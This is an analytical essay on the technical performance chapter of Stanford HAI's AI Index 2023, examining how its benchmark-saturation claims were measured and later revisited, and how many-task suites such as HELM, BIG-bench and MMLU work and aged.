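# The Technical Performance Chapter of the AI Index 2023: Benchmark Saturation and Many-Task Tests

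## What the chapter contains and how its figures were gathered

The AI Index is an annual report on trends in artificial intelligence from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). It grew out of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a Stanford project that reviews the field every few years. A steering committee from academia and industry leads the Index. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023*, the sixth edition, came out on 3 April 2023 and covers 2022. The second of its eight chapters, on technical performance, describes how well AI systems did on standard tests and what else researchers had got them to do.

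Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic and Raymond Perrault of the research institute SRI International were the co-directors that year, and Nestor Maslej of Stanford was editor in chief. The front matter lists thirteen contributors to the technical chapter. The ninth edition, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), appeared in April 2026 and also has a chapter on technical performance.

Most of the 2023 chapter is about benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. In the Visual Question Answering Challenge (VQA), for example, a system must answer an open-ended question about a picture. In 2022 the top score, the best result reported up to that date, was 84.3%, from Google's model PaLI. The human baseline, the score that a chosen group of people reached on the same benchmark, was 80.78%. HAI took that figure from the 2021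 round of the challenge.

So the best system was three and a half points ahead of people and still almost sixteen points short of 100%. Passing the human baseline is different from reaching a benchmark's ceiling, though the two are easily confused. Vanessa Parli, HAI's associate director of research programs and a member of the steering committee, made this distinction in a launch-day interview, Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023), citing VQA as a case where systems had passed people without reaching 90%. HAI drew a human baseline for only four of the 23 benchmarks in the chapter's summary chart of progress, and the top score was above it in three of those.

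A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score near its ceiling and their scores no longer show which is better. HAI used the term throughout the 2023 chapter without defining it, but the 2026 edition gives a similar definition. On VQA, the top scores were close together, with Microsoft's BEiT-3 at 84.0% in August 2022 and PaLI at 84.3% a month later. It is less clear whether 84% is near the ceiling. If it isn't, "stagnation" is the better word, because the best systems score about the same but may still have plenty of room to improve.

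### Nine parts and seven highlights

The chapter opens with a timeline of 22 events from 2022, chosen by the steering committee. The timeline runs from DeepMind's programming system AlphaCode in February to OpenAI's ChatGPT on 30 November. The chapter then has parts on images, video, language, speech and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The part on images is the longest and includes photo classification, face recognition, deepfake detection, the outlining of polyps in medical images, and visual question answering (VQA). The page on saturation is at the end of the reinforcement learning part.

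The next part covers hardware. According to HAI, the fastest systems in 2022 trained image classifiers and object detectors about 32 times faster than those of 2018, and computing speed per dollar had doubled roughly every year and a half since 2003. A part on the environment compares the carbon emissions of four language models, and the last part describes four uses of AI in science and chip design.

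At the front HAI put seven highlights:

- Yearly gains on many established benchmarks are marginal, saturation is arriving faster, and researchers are releasing broader suites of tests such as BIG-bench and HELM.
- Generative AI reached the general public through image generators such as DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion and through ChatGPT, though these systems can produce confident falsehoods.
- Single systems, among them BEiT-3, PaLI and DeepMind's Gato, increasingly cope with several kinds of task.
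- AI both harms and helps the environment: training the language model BLOOM emitted far more carbon than one passenger's flight across the United States, while an AI agent called BCOOLER cut the energy that cooling uses.
- Language models still struggle with complex planning.
- AI is starting to speed up science, with fusion research, matrix multiplication and antibody design as the examples.
- AI has begun to improve AI, as when Nvidia used it to design parts of its chips and Google used its language model PaLM to improve PaLM.

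HAI repeated the highlights on saturation, the environment and science among the ten takeaways for the whole edition. For the environment, planning and science, HAI mostly summarized the results of a few papers and projects. For saturation, its staff compiled their own series of scores by benchmark and year, so the quality of that claim depends on how they compiled those scores.

### From a paper to a point on a chart

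The chapter's appendix describes the procedure. For VQA, for example, staff searched arXiv, the open server where AI researchers post their papers, for papers with VQA results. They checked what they found against the VQA page on Papers With Code, a website that gathered reported scores into ranked tables. They dated each result by the year the paper first appeared on arXiv, but took the score from its most recent version. This left seven papers, one for each year from 2016 to 2022, with PaLI as the last.

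The charts plot only record-holders, so they omit BEiT-3, which scored 0.3 points lower. A reader therefore cannot see from the line how closely other models follow, although that closeness is part of what saturation means.

Not every benchmark went through the same steps. Sorted by the descriptions in the appendix, the 23 divide like this:

| Where the scores came from | Number | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
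| arXiv search, checked against Papers With Code | 14 | ImageNet (photo classification), MPII (body poses), Kvasir-SEG (polyps), COCO (finding objects), CIFAR-10 and STL-10 (image generation), VQA, Kinetics-400, -600 and -700 (actions in video), arXiv and PubMed (summaries of papers), SST-5 (sentiment), MMLU (questions in 57 subjects) |
| arXiv search alone | 2 | Celeb-DF (deepfakes), Procgen (simple video games) |
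| Organizers' leaderboard or challenge results | 6 | FRVT (face recognition), Cityscapes (street scenes), VCR (explaining pictures), SuperGLUE (eight language tasks), aNLI (plausible explanations), VoxCeleb (recognizing speakers) |
| Leaderboard, checked against Papers With Code | 1 | ReClor (law school entrance questions) |

Around 80% of the papers at three leading conferences (NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML) from 2022 to 2024 are on arXiv, according to *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026), so an arXiv search misses about one in five. It probably misses a smaller share of record scores, since teams have good reason to post them, and Papers With Code would have included some of the rest. HAI's staff also used sources outside arXiv when they needed to. Their ImageNet list includes a 2012 paper from a conference's proceedings, and their source for the language model GPT-2 is a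 file that OpenAI hosts.

Comparing scores is a harder problem. Two papers can report the same benchmark under different conditions, and the team behind the graph leaderboard, which collects scores with software, concedes that even people find it difficult to judge whether two results are compatible. HAI separated ImageNet results with extra training data from those without. For VQA, the appendix has a single list labeled "without the use of extra training data", yet the titles of two of its seven papers mention pre-training. The label appears to have been carried over from another entry. This doesn't change any score, but readers can't tell which conditions were the same for all the results on the VQA line.

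The dating rule can put a score in the wrong year. Suppose a team posts a paper in 2020 with a score of 85% and revises it in 2022 to report 88%. Under HAI's rule, the chart shows 88% in 2020, which makes the gain in 2022 look smaller. Older papers have had more time to be revised, so the rule should mostly make recent gains look smaller, which is the pattern HAI read as saturation. The appendix links to a specific version of most papers, in a few cases the fifth or sixth, but it doesn't list what changed between versions, so it is hard to tell how much this matters in practice.

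Some charts start before their benchmark existed. Kinetics-400 is a collection of YouTube clips whose creators described it in a May 2017 paper, but HAI's line for it begins in 2016 because the earliest paper on the list first appeared in August of that year. MMLU dates from September 2020, but its line begins in 2019. Two of the line's four sources are the papers that introduced GPT-2 and GPT-3. Both predate MMLU, so neither can have contained an MMLU score in its first version. Somebody must have run GPT-2 on MMLU later, and the staff then plotted the result at the year of the model's release.

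For Celeb-DF, the staff openly dated each detection method by the year it was introduced, even if other researchers tested it on Celeb-DF only later. The line therefore starts in 2018, although the benchmark's paper came out in September 2019. This choice is defensible because it shows what the methods of 2018 could do, whereas a line that dates results by when they were achieved shows what anyone had demonstrated by a given year. But the chapter has both kinds of line, and only the appendix reveals which is which. Dating results by the method's introduction also makes a benchmark's history look longer, and its progress slower, than it was.

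### The end of Papers With Code

The staff used Papers With Code to cross-check results for 15 of the 23 benchmarks. *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca, 2026) reports that the site launched in 2018 as a community project that linked papers to their code and reported results, and let third parties as well as authors submit scores. It joined Facebook AI in 2019, with an assurance that it would stay neutral, open and free, and disappeared in mid-2025.

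Accounts of the damage differ. López-Moreno and colleagues list historical benchmark tables and leaderboards for single tasks among the losses, and think they cannot be fully recovered, partly because outsiders contributed so many of the entries. Coursera, the online course company, dates the closure to July 2025 and says the site's data remains publicly available. Both may be right if a copy of the data survives without the live pages that people read and corrected. Either way, the addresses in the AI Index's appendix no longer lead to the tables that the staff used. A commenter in *Reviving Papers with Code*, a 2026 discussion thread, noted that the old domain now points to a list of trending papers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

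Hugging Face committed to continuing the work, but on narrower terms, as López-Moreno and colleagues explain. Papers With Code accepted results from any source, whereas Hugging Face requires a model to be publicly available on its own platform and to run in the evaluation software it supports. This excludes records set by models that companies keep private, and those records matter a good deal for a history of top scores.

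Papers with Code is also being revived. *Reviving Papers with Code*, by nielz_r of Hugging Face's open-source team, describes using AI agents to read papers at scale and build the leaderboards, with nielz_r alone verifying the results for now. When it was written, the new site covered only prominent papers already known to hold top scores. That is a reasonable way to start, but such leaderboards are of little use for finding a forgotten top score, which was the purpose of HAI's cross-check.

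HAI put the raw data behind its charts in a public folder, so readers can compare each charted number with the papers listed in the appendix.

### Which benchmarks made it in

The 23 benchmarks were chosen from a larger set. Parli told Stanford HAI in an interview that the team had analyzed about 50 benchmarks and included over 20 in the report. She said the team left some out because progress on most benchmarks had been so slight. The chapter names two of the omitted benchmarks, SQuAD 1.1 and SQuAD 2.0, which are popular tests of reading comprehension. HAI dropped them because nobody had posted a new top score. It did not publish a list of the others.

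The rule was not strict. The chapter kept ImageNet despite a gain of 0.1 percentage points, presumably because it is too well known to omit. The chapter left out SQuAD, but Stanford HAI's launch announcement, *2023 AI Index* (2023), still used it to illustrate the chapter's main finding, naming it alongside ImageNet as a benchmark that no longer seemed sufficient.

Leaving out benchmarks that showed no progress biases the sample towards those that improved, so the chapter's median improvement over the last year, 4%, is too high for the full set the staff looked at. If none of the roughly 27 missing benchmarks had improved, the median across all 50 would be zero. Parli's "some" suggests that not all of them had stalled, but leaving out stalled benchmarks such as SQuAD still makes the slowdown in HAI's own headline look smaller than it was.

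This does not show how many of the missing tests were saturated. A year without a new top score can mean that systems have reached the ceiling, that they are stuck far below it, or that researchers lost interest and stopped submitting results. HAI's stated reason for dropping SQuAD fits any of these explanations.

The age of the benchmarks skews the sample in the opposite direction. HAI needed several years of scores to draw a trend, and none of the 23 benchmarks dates from after 2020. BIG-bench and HELM, both new in 2022, appear in the timeline and the highlights but are not plotted on any chart. Older tests have had more time to saturate, so a sample of them will look more saturated than the full range of tests researchers were using in 2022. The chapter, then, probably understates how far progress had slowed on the older benchmarks it covers, and it contains little about the newer and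 harder ones.

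## How the chapter measured saturation, and whether the measure shows it

The chapter's case for saturation rests on one bar chart, with two bars for each of the 23 benchmarks. The first bar shows relative improvement over the last year, which is the change in the top score divided by the earlier top score. The second shows relative improvement since the benchmark's launch. Stanford HAI reported that all but seven benchmarks improved by less than 5% in the year. The median improvement was 4% for the year and 42.4% since launch.

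The two medians cover different lengths of time, so comparing them directly exaggerates the slowdown. The lines on the chapter's charts begin between two and ten years before 2022, with a median of five. A score that rises by 42.4% in five years rises by about 7.3% a year, so a 4% rise in one year is a little over half the usual pace. This comparison is rough, because the two medians may come from different benchmarks. Some slowing is also normal. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) pointed out that most benchmarks improve quickly soon after their release and then more slowly. The 2023 sample consisted of older benchmarks.

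### Why the bars cannot be compared

A footnote in the 2023 chapter warns against using the chart to compare benchmarks with each other, since each has different parameters. Three of the 23 show how much this matters:

| Benchmark | Earlier top score | 2022 top score | Relative gain in score | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (photo classification) | 90.9% | 91.0% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
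| MPII (body poses) | 94.1% | 94.3% | 0.2% | 3.4% |
| VoxCeleb (recognizing speakers) | 99.58% | 99.86% | 0.3% | 67% |

On VoxCeleb, a system decides whether two recordings come from the same person. Researchers report its equal error rate, the error rate at the setting where false matches and false rejections are equally common. The table's score is 100% minus this rate. In 2022 the rate fell from 0.42% to 0.14%. This two-thirds reduction in errors was one of the largest of the year, but it raised the score by only 0.28 points, one of the year's smallest gains.

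The 5% line has a similar problem. A system that scores 91% can improve by at most 9.9% in relative terms, and one that scores above 95.2% cannot improve by 5%. A system that scores 30% needs to gain only 1.5 points to reach the line. High scores therefore produce short bars almost regardless of what researchers achieved that year.

In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) give "relative improvement" a second meaning. They divide each gain by the total gain from a benchmark's first result to its latest. By their definition, ImageNet's relative improvement in 2022 was about 0.4%, because it gained 0.1 points that year out of 27.7 since 2012. Like HAI's measure, this doesn't show how much progress is still possible.

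### Saturated or stuck

The best scores on two of the charted benchmarks were far from perfect. On Celeb-DF, a test of deepfake detection, the top score in 2022 was 78 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. On SST-5, where a system sorts sentences from film reviews into five grades from very negative to very positive, the best system was right 59.8% of the time. The ceiling on SST-5 is probably below 100%, because people disagree about whether a sentence is positive or very positive. But the chapter gives no human baseline for either test, so readers can't tell how much room for improvement was left. If the best systems on these tests had similar scores, "stagnation" would be a safer description than "saturation".

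A flat line of top scores can reflect a ceiling, a lack of technical progress or a loss of interest, but it can also reflect incomplete data, because a missing record looks the same on a chart as a year without progress. Ott and colleagues estimated that Papers With Code, which HAI used to check most of its series, held only about a third of published record results. The estimate rests on a small sample, in which 14 of 365 papers contained a record that the site lacked.

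A year later, Stanford HAI drew the distinction in a footnote, explaining that improvement can also be limited because a problem is hard, and that by saturation it mostly meant scores close to perfection. The table on the same page doesn't fit this definition. It lists 15 benchmarks from the 2023 edition, including SST-5, that HAI had left out "due to saturation". Twelve had no recorded improvement in 2023, which could mean that scores had reached a ceiling or that people had moved on to other tests. Counting four more named in another footnote, HAI dropped at least 19 of the 23 benchmarks within a year.

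ImageNet, the best-known example of saturation, was one of the few benchmarks in the table where scores improved. Its top score rose by 1.54% in 2023, or about 1.4 points, which removed around 16% of the remaining errors. This gain was far larger than the tiny one in 2022, so scores can't have reached their ceiling that year.

### Flawed questions and the "42%"

Errors in a benchmark's answer key make its ceiling hard to determine. If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, a system that answers every question correctly will score about 95%, so the benchmark can be saturated at that score.

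Stanford HAI's 2026 edition gave a much higher estimate of the problem, with invalid question rates ranging from 2% on the high school mathematics part of MMLU to 42% on GSM8K, a test of grade-school arithmetic word problems. The 42% figure looks suspect because the best models score close to 100% on GSM8K, which they couldn't do if the test marked correct answers wrong on two questions in five.

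HAI's source was *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers looked for questions on which models' results didn't fit the rest of the test, for example because strong models tended to fail them and weak ones to pass. For each of nine benchmarks, human reviewers checked the 50 most suspicious questions. Precision@50, the label on the axis of HAI's chart, is the share of those 50 that the reviewers found invalid. It doesn't estimate the share of invalid questions in the whole benchmark, because the method picks out the questions most likely to be bad.

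The 42% seems wrong even as a share of the 50 questions. One question in 50 is 2%, so every percentage must be even, yet HAI's chart includes 9%, 23% and 31%. Truong and colleagues printed the number of invalid questions next to each bar, and their highest precision was 84%, which is 42 out of 50. HAI appears to have copied the counts and added percent signs.

The share of bad questions in GSM8K as a whole depends on what counts as bad. Truong and colleagues cite an earlier review that put it at about 5%. In the labels they used for their own test, 88 of 997 questions (8.8%) are marked invalid, and their reviewer found 16 more. They also checked the first 100 questions with a language model's help and judged about 30 to be invalid. About 28 of those were invalid because of faults in the automatic grading, such as marking "$7.00" wrong when the key was "7", which could be fixed without changing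 the question.

Such flaws matter most when the top scores are close together. After an earlier team revised the GSM8K test, DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, moved from third-to-last place to second.

### Is saturation arriving faster?

The chapter also states that benchmarks are reaching saturation faster than before. The bar chart does not support this claim, because it does not show how long any benchmark took to reach saturation. To show this, HAI would have needed to compare the time from release to saturation for older and newer benchmarks.

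The 2024 edition allows a crude version of this test, because Stanford HAI gave the years in which AI passed the human baseline on several tasks. AI took six years to pass it on ImageNet, from 2009 to 2015, and one year on SQuAD 1.1, a reading test from 2016. It took three years on VQA, from 2017 to 2020, and two on aNLI, a 2019 test of plausible explanations. (The 2023 edition says AI passed the aNLI baseline in 2022, which would make it three.) Apart from ImageNet, these times show no trend, and passing the human baseline isn't the same as saturation.

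Ott and colleagues had a much larger sample, with 3,765 benchmarks in vision and language. Only about half of these had results from three or more points in time. For 654 benchmarks with longer histories, the researchers used a neural network to sort 1,079 series of top scores by shape:

- 460 (43%) grew more or less continuously.
- 378 (35%) came close to their highest value early and then flattened out.
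- 241 (22%) stayed flat for a while and then jumped.

They concluded that many benchmarks quickly trend towards stagnation or saturation, a trend they called "especially marked in the recent past". This agrees with HAI, but their second group mixes saturation with stagnation, so it can't confirm a claim about saturation alone. The third group is also a reason for caution, because more than a fifth of the series went flat and later recovered.

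Any such comparison must also account for newer benchmarks having had less time to saturate. In 2022, a benchmark from 2020 could count as saturated only if it had saturated within two years, while one from 2012 could have taken ten. Among saturated benchmarks, the newer ones will therefore seem to have saturated faster even if nothing has changed. A better test would be to compare the share of benchmarks from each release year that saturated within two years.

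In 2023 Contextual AI, a company that builds language-model software, published a chart closer to the missing one. It plotted each benchmark's progress from the baseline result at its introduction towards human performance. The company found that recent benchmarks went from introduction to being solved at a very different rate from those before the AI boom. This is better evidence for HAI's claim than anything in the chapter, although "solved" here means matching human performance.

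Later editions repeated the claim more strongly. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) uses the headline "AI masters new benchmarks faster than ever" and supports it with three tests introduced in 2023. In one year, top scores rose by 18.8 points on MMMU (college-level questions with images) and by 48.9 points on GPQA (graduate-level science). On SWE-bench, where systems fix problems in real software, they rose from 4.4% to 71.7%. These gains are very large, but HAI did not compare them with first-year gains on earlier benchmarks, as the claim "faster than ever" requires.

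By 2026, Stanford HAI was writing that tests meant to last for years "are saturated in months". It reported a 30-point gain in a year on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The top score in the 2025 edition was 8.8%, so a 30-point gain would bring it to about 39%, which is fast progress but not saturation. In the body of the same chapter, HAI wrote that harder tests often stay useful for "only a few years".

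The 2026 edition also reports that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, rose from about 60% in 2024 to "close to 100%" in 2025. This is probably a percentage of the human baseline, because the accompanying chart uses that scale. HAI's own timeline gives scores of about 77% and 76% for two leading models released in September and November 2025.

AI was clearly making faster progress on some new tests, and the useful lifetimes of tests were probably getting shorter. But HAI asserted this in 2023 without measuring it, and later editions mostly added examples.

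### A formula for saturation

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) proposed a way to measure saturation directly. They separate saturation from stagnation in the same way as above and use statistics to decide when the best scores count as similar.

Their index compares the first and fifth scores on a benchmark's leaderboard, s₁ and s₅, with the amount of chance variation to expect. For a test with an effective size of n questions, they estimate the standard error of the gap as

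SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / n].

They then divide the gap by SE to get R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, and calculate the index as S = exp(−R²). If the top five scores are identical, R is 0 and S is 1. As the gap grows relative to SE, S falls towards 0. They call an S of 0.7 or more high, and 0.9 or more very high.

The result depends heavily on n. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of questions instead of the actual number, because otherwise a few huge benchmarks would appear to have almost no uncertainty. Suppose the best model scores 91% on a test with 10,000 questions, and the fifth-best scores 90%. The effective size is then 100, the standard error is about 4.1 points, and R is 0.24. This gives S ≈ 0.94, which is very high saturation. With all 10,000 questions, the standard error is 0.41 points, R is 2.4, and S ≈ 0.003, which is in the lowest category. In that case, the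 two models are clearly different by the usual 95% standard.

The second calculation is closer to standard statistical practice. It may even understate how well the test separates the models, because both models answer the same questions, and comparing them question by question usually reduces the uncertainty.

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text benchmarks, most of which they found in the reports of large AI developers. They rated 29 as high or very high, 14 of them very high. They also checked how much the ratings change with other settings:

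| Change to the default settings | Rank correlation with the default | Benchmarks that stay in the same category |
|---|---|---|
| First and third scores instead of first and fifth | 0.92 | 48.3% |
| Every test treated as a single question | 0.88 | 23.3% |
| The real number of questions | 0.92 | 18.3% |

The order of the benchmarks is fairly stable, but using the real number of questions moves 49 of the 60 into a different category. This change can only lower S, because a larger n always means a smaller standard error, so the count of 29 saturated benchmarks can only fall. "Nearly half of benchmarks are saturated" is therefore best read as a result of using the square root. The finding that larger tests are less saturated is also partly a result of the formula, which includes test size.

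The index has another limitation that matters for the 2023 chart. It treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so the top model always reaches it, and S measures only how close together the scores are. If five models all scored 20% on a very hard test, S would be 1. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that this would be stagnation, but the index doesn't distinguish stagnation from saturation. Readers also can't calculate the index from HAI's charts, which leave out the fifth-best score.

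The evidence that saturation increases with a benchmark's age is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The share of saturated benchmarks was 42.9% among those released in the previous 24 months and 54.5% among those older than 60 months, but the trend was not statistically significant. The 42.9% figure is more relevant to HAI's claim, because it means that many benchmarks saturate within two years by this measure. Showing that this had become more common would require the same figure for earlier years.

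The paper also reports that keeping test questions private does not prevent saturation. Only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, so each one accounts for 25 percentage points of the private group's saturation rate. With so few private benchmarks, the paper could easily have missed a real benefit from keeping questions private.

### How others read the claim

Scores can stop rising because AI progress is slowing or because the tests leave little room for improvement. On the day of the launch, Parli gave the second explanation, telling Stanford HAI that most benchmarks were reaching a point "where we cannot do much better, 80-90% accuracy", and called for new and more comprehensive ones. That range is too low to be a general ceiling. In the chapter, HAI described Kinetics-700, a video test with a top score of 84.0%, as still a meaningful challenge.

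The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin asked in a commentary whether AI had hit a "brick wall", and answered yes and no. One of its explanations was that scores were already so close to perfect that any further gain had to be small. But it also cited VoxCeleb as an example of slow progress, describing the fall in the error rate as "only" 0.28 percentage points. That fall had removed two thirds of the errors, which the chart makes easy to miss.

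Researchers and journalists later wrote mainly about tests losing their usefulness. Akhtar and colleagues write that widely used benchmarks have saturated quickly and no longer separate the best systems, citing the 2024 edition rather than the 2023 one. In October 2026, Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* described new benchmarks as "created and solved with clockwork regularity" and did not suggest that AI had stalled.

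In the 2024 edition, Stanford HAI wrote that the flat scores indicated either that AI capabilities had plateaued or that researchers had shifted to harder problems. The gains on GPQA and SWE-bench over the following year are hard to reconcile with a general plateau.

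## HELM, BIG-bench and MMLU: how many-task tests work and how they aged

Stanford HAI presented HELM and BIG-bench as the field's response to saturation, but the 2023 chapter contains no score from either. Both are many-task suites, collections of tests that researchers run and report together. The broadest test with its own chart is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Google's language model Flan-PaLM had the top score in 2022, 75.2%.

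HELM and BIG-bench were too new to chart. HELM also couldn't have supplied record scores, because its team had no access to some of the strongest models. Its first round of testing included none of the models HAI credited with recent MMLU records, which were Gopher, Chinchilla and versions of PaLM.

### HELM's grid

HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) comes from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which is part of HAI, the institute that publishes the AI Index. When Parli cited HELM as an example of a better benchmark in an interview with Stanford HAI, the institute was therefore recommending its own researchers' work, and she mentioned the connection. The chapter's timeline credits "Stanford researchers" without naming the center.

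In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) arranged the suite as a grid. One side has 16 core scenarios, each a combination of a task, a subject area and a language, such as answering questions in English about stories. The other side has seven kinds of metric:

| Metric | What the HELM team measured |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often the model is right, or how close its text is to a reference answer |
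| Calibration | Whether the model's stated probabilities match how often it is right |
| Robustness | Accuracy after small changes to the input, such as typos |
| Fairness | Accuracy after changes such as a switch of dialect |
| Bias | How unevenly the model's text represents men and women |
| Toxicity | How often the model produces abusive text |
| Efficiency | How long the model takes |

HELM covered 98 of the 112 possible combinations of core scenario and metric. Another 26 scenarios tested particular skills and risks, such as reasoning and the copying of copyrighted text.

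The team gave all 30 models the same prompts, usually with five solved examples before the question, and ran each test three times with different examples. Before HELM, the average model had a published result on only 17.9% of the core scenarios, and the original papers for Google's T5 and one of Anthropic's models had no tests in common. HELM raised average coverage to 96.0%, which required about $38,000 in fees for commercial models and 19,500 hours of GPU time for open ones.

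Even when every model is tested under the same conditions, the choice of question format affects the ranking, because different models did best with different formats. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Meta's OPT-175B scored 79.1% when it rated each answer choice separately, but 30.2%, close to guessing, when it saw all the choices together as in an exam.

In HELM, accuracy, robustness and fairness mostly rose and fell together, with some exceptions. For example, a model from Microsoft and Nvidia with 530 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) scored 72.6% on questions about stories, the third-best result, but only 38.9% once the team altered the inputs. Calibration was harder to predict from accuracy, since more accurate models were better calibrated on OpenBookQA, a science test, but worse calibrated on HellaSwag.

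The strongest argument for measuring more than accuracy came from BBQ, a test of social bias. The three most accurate models were the only ones whose answers to ambiguous questions leaned towards common social prejudices, which accuracy scores alone would not have shown.

Liang and colleagues also found that larger models were reliably more accurate within a family, but that size predicted accuracy poorly across families. Anthropic's model, with 52 billion parameters, ranked third for accuracy, one place behind the model with 530 billion.

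### How weak models can change the leader

The HELM team ranked models by their mean win rate, which is the share of other models a model beats on each scenario, averaged over all scenarios. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) describes this as a Borda count, a voting method in which candidates earn a point for every rival ranked below them.

Suppose model A beats model B on two of three scenarios. A's mean win rate is 0.67 and B's is 0.33, so A leads. The testers then add two weaker models, C and D:

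| Scenario | Ranking, best first | A's win rate | B's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | 3/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 | A, B, C, D | 3/3 | 2/3 |
| 3 | B, C, D, A | 0/3 | 3/3 |
| Mean | | 0.67 | 0.78 |

B now leads by 0.78 to 0.67, although neither model's score has changed on any scenario. The newcomers finished behind both models on the first two scenarios, but on the third they finished behind B but ahead of A, so A lost to them as well as to B.

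This could matter in practice because HELM's 30 models came from only 16 families, and each smaller version of a model counted as another opponent. It probably didn't change which model ranked first for accuracy, since OpenAI's text-davinci-002 won more than 90% of its comparisons. Lower-ranked models with similar records could more easily have swapped places.

Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *HELM Lite*, still preferred mean win rate for a shorter version of the suite because scenarios use different scoring rules, and it is unclear what an average of their scores would mean. They conceded that a mean win rate can't be interpreted by itself and depends on which models are compared.

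### BIG-bench and its harder successors

The HELM team first listed what they wanted to measure, which also let them state what was missing. BIG-bench (the Beyond the Imitation Game benchmark) collected tasks from the research community. Its 442 authors, from 132 institutions, released it in June 2022 with 204 tasks on subjects ranging from linguistics and biology to childhood development and software.

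Raw scores on such different tasks are hard to compare. In the data behind *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), questions about logical expressions have two answer options and questions about dates have six. Guessing therefore earns 50% on the first task and about 17% on the second. The BIG-bench team dealt with this by giving each task a low reference score, typically chance, and a high one for very good performance. They then rescaled the results:

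normalized score = 100 × (raw score − low) / (high − low).

If the high reference is 100%, a raw score of 75% becomes 50 on the logic task and 70 on the date task.

The team found that larger models did better but still scored well below human raters. Performance tended to improve gradually with size on tasks that relied on knowledge, and more often improved suddenly on tasks with several steps. In some cases, the jump appeared sudden because all-or-nothing scoring had hidden partial progress.

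Sources differ on how many tasks have a human baseline. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* says that experts attempted all of them. But according to *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023), a missing baseline was one of the reasons for excluding tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a subset that other researchers selected later in 2022. They removed any task that:

- had more than three subtasks
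- had fewer than 103 examples
- had no baseline from human raters
- used a scoring rule other than multiple choice or exact match
- had a best reported model score above that of the average human rater.

This left 23 tasks. Only the last rule concerns difficulty, so the drop from 204 to 23 doesn't show how many tasks AI had already mastered. Some of the 23 may have been hard only with the prompts researchers were using. Liang and colleagues noted in the HELM paper that more elaborate prompts, such as those that ask a model to reason in steps, could lead to qualitatively different findings, and cited the work on BIG-Bench Hard.

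BIG-Bench Hard has up to 250 questions per task and 6,511 in total. If a model scores 80% on a task with 250 questions, the standard error is about 2.5 points, so small differences on a single task mean little. The score across all the questions is much more precise.

*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (February 2025) describes the earlier suites as the de facto tests of general reasoning for several years. It identifies 11 broad skills that the 23 tasks require, including arithmetic, deduction and understanding humor, and replaces each task with a harder one that tests a similar skill.

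Its official score is an adjusted harmonic mean, so a model can't make up for failing one kind of reasoning by excelling at another. A model with 90% on one task and 10% on another has an ordinary average of 50% but a harmonic mean of only 18%. The harmonic mean would make scores look low beside those on BIG-Bench Hard even if the questions were no harder.

It is hard to say how close these suites are to their ceilings today. *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) reports that the strongest reasoning models score only modestly on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, but gives no figures. HAI had recommended the original BIG-bench as an answer to saturation, but Akhtar and colleagues left it out of their study of saturation because its leaderboard data were not up to date enough.

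### MMLU after GPT-4

On 14 March 2023, less than three weeks before the chapter came out, OpenAI reported that its new model GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU. This was 11.2 points higher than Flan-PaLM, a relative improvement of about 15%, and it removed about 45% of the remaining errors. The edition covers 2022, so leaving the result out was not a mistake, but the chapter's MMLU chart was out of date on publication. Adding GPT-4 would have shown rapid progress.

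Later MMLU records are harder to compare. In *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024), CRFM warned that developers were reporting scores obtained with non-standard prompts, and gave Google's announcement of Gemini Ultra as an example. CRFM responded with a leaderboard that uses the same simple prompts for every model and covers all 57 subjects. The original HELM and HELM Lite had used only five subjects to save money, so their MMLU scores aren't comparable with the 75.2% in the AI Index.

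MMLU also contains faulty questions. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) checked part of the test by hand, tracing questions to their original sources where possible. It found enough errors to justify a checked subset, MMLU-Redux, but correcting the errors automatically proved difficult. The ceiling on MMLU scores must therefore be somewhat below 100%.

### What became of HELM

HELM's creators had intended it to be a "living benchmark" that they would keep extending. Within about a year they found the original too cumbersome. In December 2023 they released HELM Lite, with nine scenarios and several simplifications:

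| Original HELM | HELM Lite | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Three sets of solved examples | One set | Less work, and the team hoped the overall results would stay stable |
| Robustness and fairness | Dropped | The team's simple measures closely followed accuracy |
| Calibration | Dropped | Many newer models did not reveal their probabilities |
| Ranking of search results | Dropped | Very expensive to run |

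The savings made room for new subjects, including medicine, law and translation. GPT-4 came first. GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version, did worse because it followed instructions less well, and the team marked down correct answers in the wrong format. They argued that a program reading the output needs the right format. The ranking therefore measures how well a model keeps to a format as well as what it knows.

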